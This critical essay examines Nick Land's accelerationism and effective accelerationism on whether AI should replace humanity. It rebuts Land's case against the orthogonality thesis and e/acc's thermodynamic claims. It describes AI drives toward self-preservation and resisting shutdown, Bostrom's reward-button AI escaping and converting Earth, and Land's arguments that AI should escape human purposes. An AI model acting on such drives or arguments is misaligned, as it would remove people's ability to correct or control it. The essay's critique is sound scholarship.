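# Nick Land and effective accelerationism on whether humanity should continue

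## The question, and Nick Land's writing of the 1990s

Most thinking about the long-term future assumes that humans or their descendants will be the ones living in it. That assumption needs a reason if machines could one day think or have experiences as people do. One view is that intelligence or consciousness is what matters, and that nothing important is lost if another kind of mind carries it on. Another is that human continuity matters in itself, meaning the survival of humanity and its descendants as the beings who inhabit and shape the future. Intelligence could also continue into the future without consciousness, because a machine might solve every problem that people can solve and feel nothing.

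Few writers have raised the question as forcefully as Nick Land and the effective accelerationists. Land, an English philosopher, argued from the early 1990s that capital is a form of artificial intelligence that will leave humanity behind. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and borrowed from Land, calls for faster technical growth, above all in AI. Critics accuse both of successionism, the view that AI ought to replace humanity or that it would be good if it did.

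That accusation can conflate four different attitudes. Someone may predict that machines will replace humanity without wishing for it. Someone may be indifferent, thinking it does not matter in itself whether the future belongs to humans or to other minds. Someone may want the replacement, and only this attitude is successionism proper. And someone may work for it, by building the machines or by fighting attempts to restrain them. None of these entails the rest. For example, an engineer who thinks the outcome is inevitable might help bring it about for a salary and regret it. But indifference easily turns into wanting the replacement, because it takes only the further belief that the machines would be better minds.

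### Land at Warwick

Land was born in 1962 and lectured in philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998, according to his publisher's page, Passage Publishing's *Nick Land*. In 1995 he and the cyberfeminist philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group of students, artists and theorists who saw computing, genetics and market economics as versions of one self-regulating process. The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) describes a life of amphetamines and rave music that ended in a breakdown and Land's departure from academia. He resurfaced in Shanghai in the early 2000s and became a leading writer of the anti-democratic far right. The critic Benjamin Noys, not Land, coined the word "accelerationism", which now covers a family of views that the joint growth of capitalism and technology should be sped up,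 or cannot be stopped.

Land started from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari argue that capitalism dissolves every fixed order it meets. A peasant who becomes a wage labourer is no longer tied to a village, a lord, a trade or a place in a family line, and can sell his labour wherever its price is highest. Deleuze and Guattari call this loosening deterritorialization. They thought that capitalism also rebuilds orders, through the state and the family, and they asked whether a revolutionary should withdraw from the world market or push its dissolving movement further.

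Land answered that one should push, and he extended the list of things to dissolve. Deleuze and Guattari had already denied that desire belongs to a person. Land inferred that the human being, as an owner of desires and a maker of decisions, is one more fixed order like the village. He wrote that "the social order and the anthropomorphic subject share a history, and an extinction." This is a large step, because when markets broke up guilds and villages, the people who lived in them survived and mostly went on wanting food, children and company. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a Lithuanian study of Land's concept of capital, adds that Land read his sources selectively. In 1980 Deleuze and Guattari warned that deterritorialization can go badly wrong, and Land dismissed the warning.

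### How the loop works

Land never sets the mechanism out in order, but it can be pieced together from his essays. Prices show what is scarce and what sells, without anyone needing to understand the whole market. A firm that finds a faster or cheaper method earns more, and its rivals copy it or fail. The profits pay for better equipment, which speeds up production again. Once the equipment includes computers, this loop begins to improve its own means of finding improvements. Land writes in *Meltdown* that markets "learn to manufacture intelligence."

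Humans are parts of this process because they invent, work, buy and invest. But firms count wages as a cost, and Land defines industrial technology as a substitute for human activity that a firm would otherwise have to pay for. As machines improve, humans become the slow and expensive parts. They also obstruct the process when they defend families, customs, laws and states against the market. Land groups these defences together as the "Human Security System".

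The driving force is positive feedback, a term from cybernetics, the science of control and communication. A thermostat works by negative feedback. If it is set to 20 °C in a room at 16 °C, and the heating closes half the remaining gap every ten minutes, the room warms to 18, then 19, then 19.5. If an open window cools the room, the heating warms it again. Positive feedback enlarges a difference instead of shrinking it. A factory owner with 100 machines who reinvests a 10 per cent profit each year has 110 machines after one year, 121 after two and about 259 after ten, because the machines added each year increase the next year's profit.

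Land quotes the philosopher Kenneth Sayre for the engineers' standard reply that unchecked positive feedback destroys the system it runs in. In *Fanged Noumena*, the 2011 collection of his essays, Land answers by separating two kinds of runaway. A short-range runaway only adds more of the same and collapses, as a speculative bubble does. In a long-range runaway, the system redesigns itself as it grows. If the factory's new machines are also better ones, so that the rate of profit climbs by one percentage point a year from 10 per cent, there are 386 machines after ten years instead of 259. Land has in mind changes of kind as well as of speed. One of his examples is the chemist Ilya Prigogine's work in thermodynamics on dissipative structures, which are patterns that maintain themselves by using up a flow of energy. Land does not offer any way to tell, before the crash, which kind of runaway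 is under way.

### Three texts

"Circuitries" (1992) contains Land's plainest forecast. He allows that artificial intelligence might need "a few decades" to overtake the biological kind, and calls it superstition to expect human dominion to last for centuries more. He expects thinking to move from people to machines, and writes that "Human brains are to thinking what mediaeval villages were to engineering." The essay is therefore strong evidence that Land was predicting humanity's displacement. It also supports reading him as indifferent to it, because he mocks Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, for worrying whether the new science would do good or evil, and announces that "we no longer judge at all." Someone who has given up judging has no grounds for preferring the machines either. But Land also says that humanity "recedes like a loathsome dream", and this disgust is hard to reconcile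 with neutrality.

"Machinic Desire" (1993) opens with the film *Blade Runner*, in which artificial humans pass for real ones, and Land sides with the artificial humans. In the paper's best-known image, he describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". The invader has to build itself from its enemy's resources, which are human money, work and appetite. Land means this as more than a metaphor. He holds that the end state of a self-building process is at work from the beginning, so banks, factories and computers are early components of the intelligence they eventually produce.

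On a less exotic reading, an imagined future shapes the present because investors pay today for machines they expect tomorrow. This influence works through human expectations, so people keep the role that Land wants to deny them.

The same essay contains his best analogy for how a part becomes dispensable. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals, and that carbon molecules began as components of those crystals. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that the carbon molecules took over more and more of the copying until they no longer needed the clay, and that something similar is now happening to humans. If Cairns-Smith was right, something that starts out dependent can later become independent, but that doesn't mean every dependent thing will.

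"Machinic Desire" also goes beyond forecasting. Land writes that revolution "must" go in the opposite direction to socialist regulation, towards ever freer markets in the processes "that are tearing down the social field." This is a programme, so it counts as working for the replacement. But nobody needs to push a process that cannot fail. Land had already answered this objection in "Circuitries", where he says that the loop itself produces the pushing. His answer is consistent, but it leaves him no basis for recommending anything. By this account the loop produces his opponents' resistance too, so he cannot call it a mistake or call his own enthusiasm an insight.

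Land read "Meltdown" at the Virtual Futures conference at Warwick in May 1994. It contains a sentence still associated with him, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The most obvious reading is that humans go extinct, but Land could also mean that everyone changes past recognition, because the essay is full of people of a sort, with implants and altered genes, and he expects machines to push the working class towards "cyborg hybridization". Such descendants might even count as a continuation of humanity. His remark that "intelligent infections tend their hosts" also counts against extinction. But in another line he calls man "drag", a problem for capital to overcome, which is hard to read as benign.

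A list of dates comes just before the famous sentence: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. Each gap is half the one before (256 years, 128, 64 and so on down to 1), so the series runs out in 2012. Read as a forecast, it failed, and the looser estimate in "Circuitries" has held up far better.

"Meltdown" contains Land's most extreme prediction and adds an argument for indifference. Land says that judging an infection from outside requires being at least partly insulated from it, and he thinks nobody is insulated from capital. This argument is weak, because patients judge their own illnesses all the time. Land also works for the outcome he predicts, calling for tactics that dismantle the past and treating all political institutions as targets. He says explicitly that hope and aspiration are beside the point. The relish in his prose suggests that he does want the outcome,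 but relish in a performance piece is poor evidence of a considered view.

### Whose aims?

The main objection to this is that capital has no aims. People buy, sell, own and take the profits, and "what capital wants" is shorthand for the combined result of what they want. If people stopped buying, the loop would stop, and if they changed the laws of property and taxation, it would run differently. Noys (2025) makes the political version of this objection in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, arguing that accelerationists turn technology from a social reality into a mythic force and neglect the question of who controls it. Land concedes part of the point in "CyberGothic", an essay from later in the decade, where he admits that even complex machines cannot yet reproduce on their own and so remain parasites on human society.

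His best answer concerns the owners. In "Machinic Desire" the rich man striving to double ten billion dollars is a "servo-mechanism", a device that corrects a machine's course towards a setting fixed from outside. In "Meltdown" the investing class does well only by conforming to the rule of maximum profit. The argument is that, under competition, an owner who puts leisure, beauty or the welfare of the staff ahead of returns will tend to lose ground to one who does not. Control of capital will then drift to people who follow the rule, so their private aims explain very little. Land describes capital with the biologists' term teleonomy, which means purposiveness without a purpose in anyone's mind, as when a wing is "for" flying. He compares buyers' demand to an addiction that the supplier helps to create.

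This answer seriously weakens the claim that owners freely steer the economy, but it establishes less than Land needs. Although competition may give the system a direction that nobody chose, that direction is towards profit. Whether profit leads to a world without people depends on further facts, such as whether machines could one day own property and trade with one another. In a related criticism of Land's work as a whole, the philosopher Reza Negarestani argues in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) that finding a trait among the winners does not show that the process selected for it. Growing machine intelligence may be what the market selects for, or a by-product of a few profitable decades. Negarestani also points out that people make the environment in which selection happens, and can remake it. The objection makes Land's prediction conditional on choices about law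 and ownership that his theory treats as insignificant, though it does not refute the prediction.

### Recent readings

Vincent Lê, an Australian philosopher, has done the most to present the 1990s essays as one argument. His book *Unknown Lands* (2025) starts from Land's early readings of Schopenhauer, Nietzsche, Freud and Bataille. Hurst reports in *Land Down Under* (2026) that Lê wrote most of the book in 2017 and 2018, so his interpretation took shape before e/acc existed. In *The no-human future* (2026), an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Lê argues that Land changed sides but kept a single motive, which was to attack the human habit of putting ourselves at the centre of reality. Around 1988 Land expected an uprising against capitalism to carry out this attack. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism's own technology would do it better, because a coming superintelligence shows how limited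 and accidental the human mind is.

On that reading, replacement is a cure for vanity, as death is in older philosophy, and one can take the cure without wishing to die. But Lê also calls the result an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction", and someone ecstatic about extinction is not indifferent to it. Tuomas used the same word four years earlier. Tuomas reads Land as welcoming capital's escape from human control and regretting only that capital is still too human, which puts Land among those who want the replacement. Tuomas doubts that the escape has happened and, in a version of Sayre's warning about unchecked feedback, objects that Land ignores the climate crisis, which might wreck the process before it is complete.

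Other readers accept Land's diagnosis without the apocalypse. Spike Art Magazine argues that his prediction is coming true as a slow erosion of intellect and labour protection, without a singularity. Rios (2025), in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, values the early texts for their picture of a queer future and notes that Land now tends to disown them as the product of "another life".

Land has not disowned the loop. The New Yorker reports that at a party in San Francisco in early 2026, he told a crowd of young AI workers that the feedback between commerce and technology is the true engine of history, and that its destination is not for humans. The musician Grimes asked him whether machines could serve human ends or would simply eat the universe. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that the second was more beautiful. His prediction gives her no reason to believe this now, and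 his 1990s essays do not provide one either. He tried to supply one in the 2010s, when he rejected the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

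## Land's case that intelligence should not serve human ends, 2010s

Land made this case on a blog he began in 2013, and a selection of its posts later became the book *Xenosystems*. In the 1990s he had predicted that machines would leave humanity behind, and mocked people who asked whether that would be good. Now he answered their question. He argued that intelligence is the only thing an intelligent being can consistently value for its own sake, so a mind that serves human purposes is stunted. This is an argument about values that readers can test step by step.

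### Orthogonality and the basic drives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something a mind wants for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand physics, markets and human morality better than anyone alive and still turn the planet into paperclips, because nothing it learned would make it care about anything else.

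Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends the stronger claim that a strange or petty goal adds no special difficulty to building a superintelligence.

Neither version is a forecast. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises the move from Bostrom's claim about which minds are possible to the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. This move exaggerates the danger of hostile AI. The distinction also matters for judging Land, because an argument that paperclip maximisers are unlikely would not refute Bostrom's claim that such minds are possible.

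The AI researcher Steve Omohundro added a theory of "basic AI drives" in 2008. Whatever goal a machine has, it will usually achieve more by staying switched on, gaining resources and improving itself. Suppose the paperclip machine makes 1,000 clips a day, and can spend ten days rebuilding itself to make 2,000. Over 100 days it makes 180,000 clips if it rebuilds and 100,000 if it doesn't. So it rebuilds itself, although it doesn't value being more capable for its own sake. For Bostrom and Yudkowsky, these drives make a petty goal dangerous, because the machine has a use for everyone's resources and a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

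### Land's argument

Land accepted the drives and denied that they serve anything else. He spread his case over "Against Orthogonality", "Will-to-Think", "Stupid Monsters" and other posts. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Almost any goal makes it useful for a mind to survive, gain resources and become more intelligent.
2. These drives are the only values that belong to intelligence itself.
3. A mind that pursues intelligence for its own sake will outdo a mind with any other fixed goal.
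4. Human values are therefore a brake on intelligence, and holding AI to them is both futile and mistaken.

Hardly anyone disputes that intelligence is useful for almost any goal. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a 2017 blog post against Land's conclusion, calls this part of Land's case irrefutable and gives the example that a person who wants to read *Hamlet* has to learn to read. There are rare exceptions, such as a machine whose only goal is to switch itself off. Land's claim that nothing else is a real value is harder to defend.

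### Can a means become an end?

In "Against Orthogonality", Land writes that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes." As evidence, he says that nature has never produced a final value except through the overgrowth of an instrumental one. The taste for sweetness is a plausible example, since it once led animals to energy and people now enjoy sweeteners that contain almost none. Love of children, curiosity and the sense of justice may have similar histories.

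But this history gives no reason to favour intelligence over evolution's other results. If love and music, like curiosity, evolved from useful means, all three are now final values for the creatures that have them, which fits Bostrom's thesis rather well. Pollack grants that Land may be right about where values come from, but replies that in a world without any higher purpose he may choose whatever goals he likes, including the happiness of human societies. Land calls such attachments "monkey business", and Pollack answers that he is "with the monkeys".

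Land also omits one of the drives in Omohundro's paper. He lists self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity, but not the drive to protect the final goal from change. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to protect that goal, because it would make fewer paperclips without it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not want anyone killed.

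In "Will-to-Think", Land answers with a different pill, one that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he could only understand after taking it. Land believes anyone who thinks seriously is in this position. He reduces the choice to whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing right, and argues that anyone who says yes and gives reasons is already relying on thought. In "Stupid Monsters", he applies this to machines. He argues that an advanced mind acts on itself whenever it thinks, so it would examine its goal instead of simply obeying it. He cites humans as a precedent, because evolution shaped us to spread our genes but failed to make us care about doing so.

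This is the best argument in *Xenosystems*, and a strong one against freezing present human values and handing them to a machine. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who reviewed the book in 2024, agrees on this point and says she would take the pill. She argues that our values are too crude to apply to the universe until we have thought them through. A rabbit's values, for example, don't specify how the stars should be arranged.

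Still, Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a gentler pill, or first work out which of his values he would be sorry to lose. And trusting intelligence as a guide to what is right does not make intelligence itself what is right. A patient can trust a doctor's judgement as the best guide to their health without valuing that judgement above their health.

Taylor also doubts that Land has ruled out the paperclip maximiser, which may already have thought for a very long time and found nothing it wished to change. But she rejects Bostrom's graph too, arguing that intelligence and goals are related. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement, a trader can keep swapping their drinks and collecting pennies for ever. Removing all such inconsistencies takes an enormous amount of computation, so only very intelligent minds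 come close to having a single coherent goal. Yet two perfectly coherent minds can still want different things, so a paperclip maximiser remains possible.

Taylor expects a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser to agree for perhaps a million years. Both would turn most of the Earth into computers, harvest the sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy before they disagreed about what to do with it all. She thinks human influence on the far future may end up resembling the QWERTY keyboard, an accident of history that later technology never quite removed. Her conjecture shows that someone can reject Land's theory of value without expecting a recognisably human future.

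Vincent Lê draws on Nietzsche to defend Land's side of the dispute. His thesis *Artificial Will* (2024) argues that Bostrom and Negarestani both model artificial minds on human capacities and ends. Urbanomic's chapter of the same title develops this case, grouping the two together because both refuse to derive what a mind ought to pursue from what a mind is. Bostrom thinks a designer could give a machine almost any goal, while Negarestani thinks a true intelligence must be able to revise its own goals indefinitely. The chapter replies that every goal, chosen or given, requires what Nietzsche called power, meaning resources, creativity and greater ability. It concludes that because no mind can will anything without willing the means, the pursuit of means is built into every mind and is its true end.

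The last step does not follow. Land makes a similar inference at the end of "Will-to-Think", where "Pythia", named after the oracle at Delphi, stands for an unrestrained superintelligence. He says that whatever we consistently want leads through Pythia, so Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but it does not follow that oxygen is what he really wants. Lê has a good case that every capable mind will have a drive towards power, but to show that this drive is the mind's only true end, he would need a further reason to discount everything the mind wants power for.

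### Would the pure thinker win?

Land doesn't need to win all of these exchanges, because he thinks competition will settle the matter. In "Will-to-Think" he asks who will win when some minds decide to think without limits and others decide not to. He answers in "Against Orthogonality" that a mind that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that directs itself towards anything else.

Suppose two machines can each double their resources every year by reinvesting everything. One values only intelligence. The other values paperclips, but makes none until it has no rivals left. They grow at the same rate. If the paperclip machine instead spends 1 per cent of its resources on clips each year, it grows by a factor of 1.99 instead of 2. After 50 years it has 78 per cent of its rival's resources, and after 500 years 8 per cent. Land's claim therefore holds only if the paperclip machine's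 goal uses resources that it cannot put off spending, and if the race goes on long enough for the difference to matter.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a later defence of Land's position, argues that a goal like making paperclips could put a machine at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a rough human concept about bits of bent wire. A machine whose understanding of physics keeps changing has to keep working out what the word now refers to, while a rival that simply values greater ability does not. The post concludes that goals which run directly through intelligence have "a systematic Darwinian advantage". It does not claim that the winners would be guaranteed to be compatible with humans. The proposal is reasonable, but "intelligence" is also a rough human concept, and nobody knows how large the disadvantage would be.

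The race might also end early if one machine got far enough ahead to suppress every rival. Selection between minds would then stop, whatever that machine valued. The post's reply is that keeping control of a whole galaxy would itself demand constant, difficult thought. It would, but a paperclip maximiser could do all that thinking for the sake of the paperclips. Taylor asks how anyone would defeat such a machine if it already existed, and Land's posts do not answer the question.

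A mind that loves thinking for its own sake may also think about the wrong things. A machine absorbed in number theory could lose to a less intelligent neighbour that was building weapons. Taylor suspects that Land's thinkers would understand a conflict better but might be less ready to fight it. Competition rewards the ability to win, and Land gives no good reason to expect that this ability will always coincide with a love of thought.

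### Winning and being better

Even if one mind were certain to outcompete another, that would not show that it deserved to win. Justifying the result requires a reason to welcome it, a point Negarestani makes directly about Land's argument. Grey squirrels have displaced red ones across most of England, but nobody infers that the world is better for having grey squirrels instead of red ones.

Land answers, as he did in "Meltdown", that nobody stands far enough outside the process to judge it. In "Hell-Baked", where he calls himself a Social Darwinist, he adds that ages of slaughter produced everything we value, including our standards of value.

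But a standard's origin does not discredit it, since people do arithmetic reliably with brains that evolved for other purposes. Land's own standard, victory, could also count against him. If governments held AI to human values for a thousand years, restraint would be the better policy by that standard. Land could reply that restraint would eventually fail. But then he would only be predicting again, and "mistaken" in his conclusion would mean no more than "futile".

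Land is more convincing when he says that human extinction is not an objection to his theory, since an unwelcome prediction can be correct. But the prospect of extinction is an excellent reason to try to prevent it, and the only argument against trying is the claim that it would be futile.

Land's blog makes clear that he wanted machines to replace humanity, which his 1990s essays had left open. In "Romantic Delusion" he calls organising society to meet human needs "a degraded perversion". In "Pythia Unbound" he comments on Bostrom's scenario of an AI whose reward button is pressed each time it answers a question well. Asked to cure a rare disease, the AI supplies the design for a virus that is really a tiny machine, and the virus converts the Earth into equipment for pressing the button. Land cheers the AI's escape, and his only criticism is that it should also forget the button and work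 on its own mind. This is successionism, and the reason Land gives for it is that the machine would be more intelligent.

Land's argument leaves out consciousness. In "What is Intelligence?" he defines intelligence as the local production of order by systems that correct themselves based on results, and a system could do that without feeling anything. Guillaume Verdon later tried to fill this gap by arguing that selection favours conscious minds. Negarestani's alternative does not depend on biology. He treats being human as a status that any being could acquire if it can give reasons and accept correction, and he says that we would owe such a being recognition and freedom from domination. He could therefore accept heirs from outside our species who met those conditions.

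### No time to decide

By 2017 Land was arguing that the debate had come too late. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* returns to the feedback loop of the 1990s essays and adds that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." Land now also argues that the time available for any decision is shrinking, though people assume they will always have as much time to think as they used to.

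A law that takes two years to write can arrive in time if the technology it regulates changes every four years, but it arrives four versions late if the technology changes every six months. Land expects institutions to fall further behind until they no longer control what happens to them. Accelerationists reply "You're finally saying that now?" when people announce that something must be done.

Much of this fairly describes how regulation lags behind technology. But the time left for a decision depends partly on other decisions, such as whether to pause. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and they used the delay to draw up safety guidelines the following year. Land would expect such a pause to collapse among commercial rivals, and he might be right, since the biologists were a small group with little money at stake. But whether a pause holds depends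 on incentives and enforcement, not only on how fast events move.

If Land is right that nobody can decide anything in time, then calls to accelerate are as pointless as calls to slow down. He partly accepts this in his four-page essay on accelerationism, where he praises a younger group of "unconditional" accelerationists, who attach the process to neither left-wing nor right-wing aims. Yet in the same essay he writes that the point of analysing capitalism "is to do more of it". This is advice, which is useless unless readers have time to act on it, and if they do, they also have time to refuse. "Will-to-Think" had told readers to trust thought above everything else, but in the accelerationism essay Land tells them they have almost no time left to think. He could reconcile the two by leaving the thinking to machines, but people would have to decide to do that before the machines had done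 the thinking.

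## The physics argument of effective accelerationism, 2022 to 2023

The founders of effective accelerationism kept Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but were optimistic about where it leads and looked to physics for support. In May 2022, four Twitter users calling themselves Beff Jezos, Bayeslord, Zestular and Creatine Cycle announced the movement, e/acc for short, in a newsletter. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about the dangers of AI. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos introduced e/acc on Twitter as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". By 2023, the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had added "e/acc" to their profiles.

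In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded Extropic, a company designing computers based on thermodynamics. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast later that month (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*) that he had wanted to counter the growing online pessimism about technology with "viral optimism", and that he had written the manifesto with Bayeslord, whose identity remained secret. The manifesto, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared in July 2022. It is a list of short points that begins with the origin of life and goes on to minds that no longer depend on biology.

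### From heat to capitalism

The manifesto begins with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an outside energy source tends to settle into forms that absorb and dissipate that energy well. Verdon and Bayeslord derive from it a law that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into more entropy. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can be turned into work, and entropy is roughly energy too spread out to use. On this account, life makes copies of itself because more copies use up more free energy.

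Effective accelerationists then apply the law to evolution, which they treat as a special case of it. They see intelligence as the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale, because an animal that recognises patterns can find food without waiting for its descendants to evolve. In their account, consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale, in "a simple phase transition", as when water freezes. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and they consider capitalism a form of intelligence because it directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation. They conclude that people should speed the process up, following the "will of the universe". They also profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds need not run on living cells.

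Much of this has little to do with thermodynamics. The threshold for consciousness is an assumption, and the step to capitalism depends on economics. A factory that dumps its waste in a river may capture more resources than a cleaner rival and leave civilisation worse off. Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, points out that England does not extend his theory to economics. But the first step is a claim about physics, and England's papers provide a way to check it.

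### Crooks and England

The word "exponentially" comes from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks proved in the late 1990s. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, derives its simplest form:

P(path) / P(exact reversal) = exp(Q/kT)

Q is the heat that the path releases into its surroundings, T is the temperature of those surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If Q is 10kT, the path is about 22,000 times, or exp(10) times, as likely as its reversal. Scientific American gives the example of a cup of coffee. As it cools, the coffee releases so much heat compared with kT that nobody ever sees a cold cup warm itself up.

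The relation compares a process with its own reversal, and does not rank different futures by the energy they consume. Suppose one path releases 10kT of heat and another releases 2kT. The first is 22,000 times likelier than its reversal, and the second is about 7 times likelier than its own. If the first path's reversal has a chance of one in a trillion and the second's has a chance of one in a hundred, the first path has a chance of about two in a hundred million and the second about 7 per cent, so the path that releases less heat is over three million times likelier. Similarly, burning a log releases a lot of heat, and ash never turns back into a log, but an unlit log can lie in a shed for decades.

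Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, raises this problem for dissipative adaptation itself and credits an anonymous referee. A path that absorbs work is favoured over its reversal, but not necessarily over a different route from the same starting point.

England knew that comparing two futures takes more than the Crooks relation. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, work out what else it takes. In slightly simplified notation, their result for futures A and B is:

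ln(P(A)/P(B)) = ΔS + ΔR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. S measures how many microscopic arrangements count as a given future. R is the logarithm of the chance of going back from that future to the start, which is higher when fewer barriers stand in the way. Ψ is the average heat released in getting there, in units of kT, and Φ allows for how much that heat varies between occasions.

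Only Ψ resembles the manifesto's law, and the other terms can outweigh it. Suppose A and B have equal S and R, but A releases 30 units of heat on average and B releases 10. If A's Φ is 23 units higher, the total is 20 − 23 = −3, so B is about 20 times likelier. Perunov and colleagues explicitly do not predict that the paths which maximise average dissipation alone will be the likely ones. They expect driven matter to favour states that form through reliable dissipation, when the other factors are equal.

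They illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three states of equal energy. They make the energy of the left-hand state, and of the barrier in front of it, rise and fall in a regular cycle. If the barrier's resting height is 10kT, the particle is about 148 times more likely to hop left than right at the best moment in the cycle, and only the hops to the left release heat. In this example, the more likely hop is also the one that dissipates energy. But the researchers chose the cycle so that a return from either side would be equally likely, which removes one of the terms that could have made likelihood and dissipation differ.

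Another difficulty for Verdon is that Ψ measures the heat released on the way to a state, not the energy the state goes on to consume. Marsh cites a simulated chemical system by Kachman, Owen and England in which absorbing work drove an irreversible change that left the chemicals less able to absorb work than before. This can happen because a system may keep rearranging itself while it absorbs energy and settle once it reaches a form that absorbs little. The result contradicts the manifesto's picture of matter becoming ever better at consuming energy.

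England's earlier work on living things does not support the manifesto's argument either. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), England derived a lower bound on the heat that anything must produce when it copies itself. The entropy produced must be at least ln(g/δ), where g is the rate of copying and δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into its ingredients. If copying is a thousand times faster than decay, the minimum is about 6.9 units. Producing more entropy than the minimum doesn't make anything copy itself faster.

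Kolchinsky argues that even this bound does not connect heat with growth and decay in the way people usually suppose. For a population of n replicators, the same reasoning gives a minimum of ln(g/δ) + ln n for each copy, which rises without limit as the population grows. No real replicator could satisfy such a requirement. The mistake is to assume that each replicator has a fixed chance of turning back into the materials it came from. Real replicators can break down into different waste products. Growth and decay are then separate processes, and no universal law connects their rates with the heat produced.

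England proposes that driven matter can organise itself to suit its surroundings without reproduction or natural selection. Physicists are still testing the idea, and *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) calls it a hypothesis. The proposal falls far short of a law that favours larger civilisations. Verdon told Fridman that people produce far more heat than a rock of similar mass. That is true of a rock in the shade, but a black rock in the sun turns nearly all the light it absorbs into heat at once, so matter does not have to be alive to produce heat quickly.

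### Fisher's theorem

In the manifesto, Verdon and Bayeslord use a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher to argue against regulation. As they state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, or how much its members differ in fitness. They infer that a civilisation needs many competing firms, technologies and ways of life to keep adapting. They think regulators reduce this variety because a simpler system is easier to control, and that the regulators' forecasts will fail anyway because an economy is so chaotic.

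Suppose, for example, that half a population leaves 1.0 descendants each per generation and the other half leaves 1.2. The fitter type makes up about 86 per cent of the population after 10 generations and 99 per cent after 25. Average fitness rises from 1.10 to 1.17 and then to almost 1.20 because the fitter type displaces the other, although neither type has improved.

This may be acceptable when the types are bakeries. If one fails, its staff can work for the bakery that beat it, and its customers can buy bread there. But if the types are humans and AIs, the average can rise by the same arithmetic while humans disappear. Fitness here means only success in leaving copies, so a rising average does not show that anyone is better off.

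The theorem doesn't support leaving competition alone either. In the example, the variance falls from 0.01 to less than 0.005 after 10 generations and about 0.0004 after 25, because selection reduces the differences it acts on. Keeping the variance high requires a supply of new types or protection for the losing ones. A government that breaks up a monopoly is protecting the losing ones. Verdon accepts part of this, since he told Fridman that he wanted open-source AI to stay close behind the leading companies so that none could dominate the market. His argument against concentrated power is good, but it supports balancing competitors rather than letting the fittest win.

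The manifesto also says that if every species in our evolutionary tree had feared "evolutionary forks", humans would never have emerged. But a fork can leave both branches alive. People who fear replacement by machines fear the outcome in Fisher's example, where one branch takes over.

### Why help the universe?

Even if the physics were right, it would only predict what is likely to happen. Verdon adds the value judgement in the interview, saying that adaptation brought us here and "that process is good and we should keep it going." Torres objects in Truthdig that Verdon confuses what is with what ought to be. Adaptation also produced smallpox, and we have no duty to help it.

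When Fridman asked whether people should be wary of reducing civilisation to an equation, Verdon compared thermodynamics to gravity, which we obey whether we believe in it or not. But an aeroplane still obeys gravity as it climbs, and a village that never grows obeys thermodynamics as strictly as a galactic empire does. Verdon also says that we are not "on stiff rails", because the laws only make some futures likelier than others, and optimism helps to bring about the good ones. This avoids Land's difficulty of urging people to push a process that cannot fail. It also means that people have a choice, so they need a reason to prefer the future Verdon recommends. He tells Fridman that physics makes the future "better and grander statistically", but physics has no quantity that measures whether one future is better than another.

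Verdon measures progress by energy use because he considers it objective and hard to game. E/acc wants civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much energy as its planet receives in sunlight. A Type II uses the whole output of its star, which for our sun is about two billion times more, and a Type III uses the output of a galaxy. Effective altruists, Verdon says, instead measure good and bad feelings. He argues that people could raise that score by stimulating their brains directly or scrolling through TikTok forever, and then fall into decay. He also rejects GDP because the value of money shifts.

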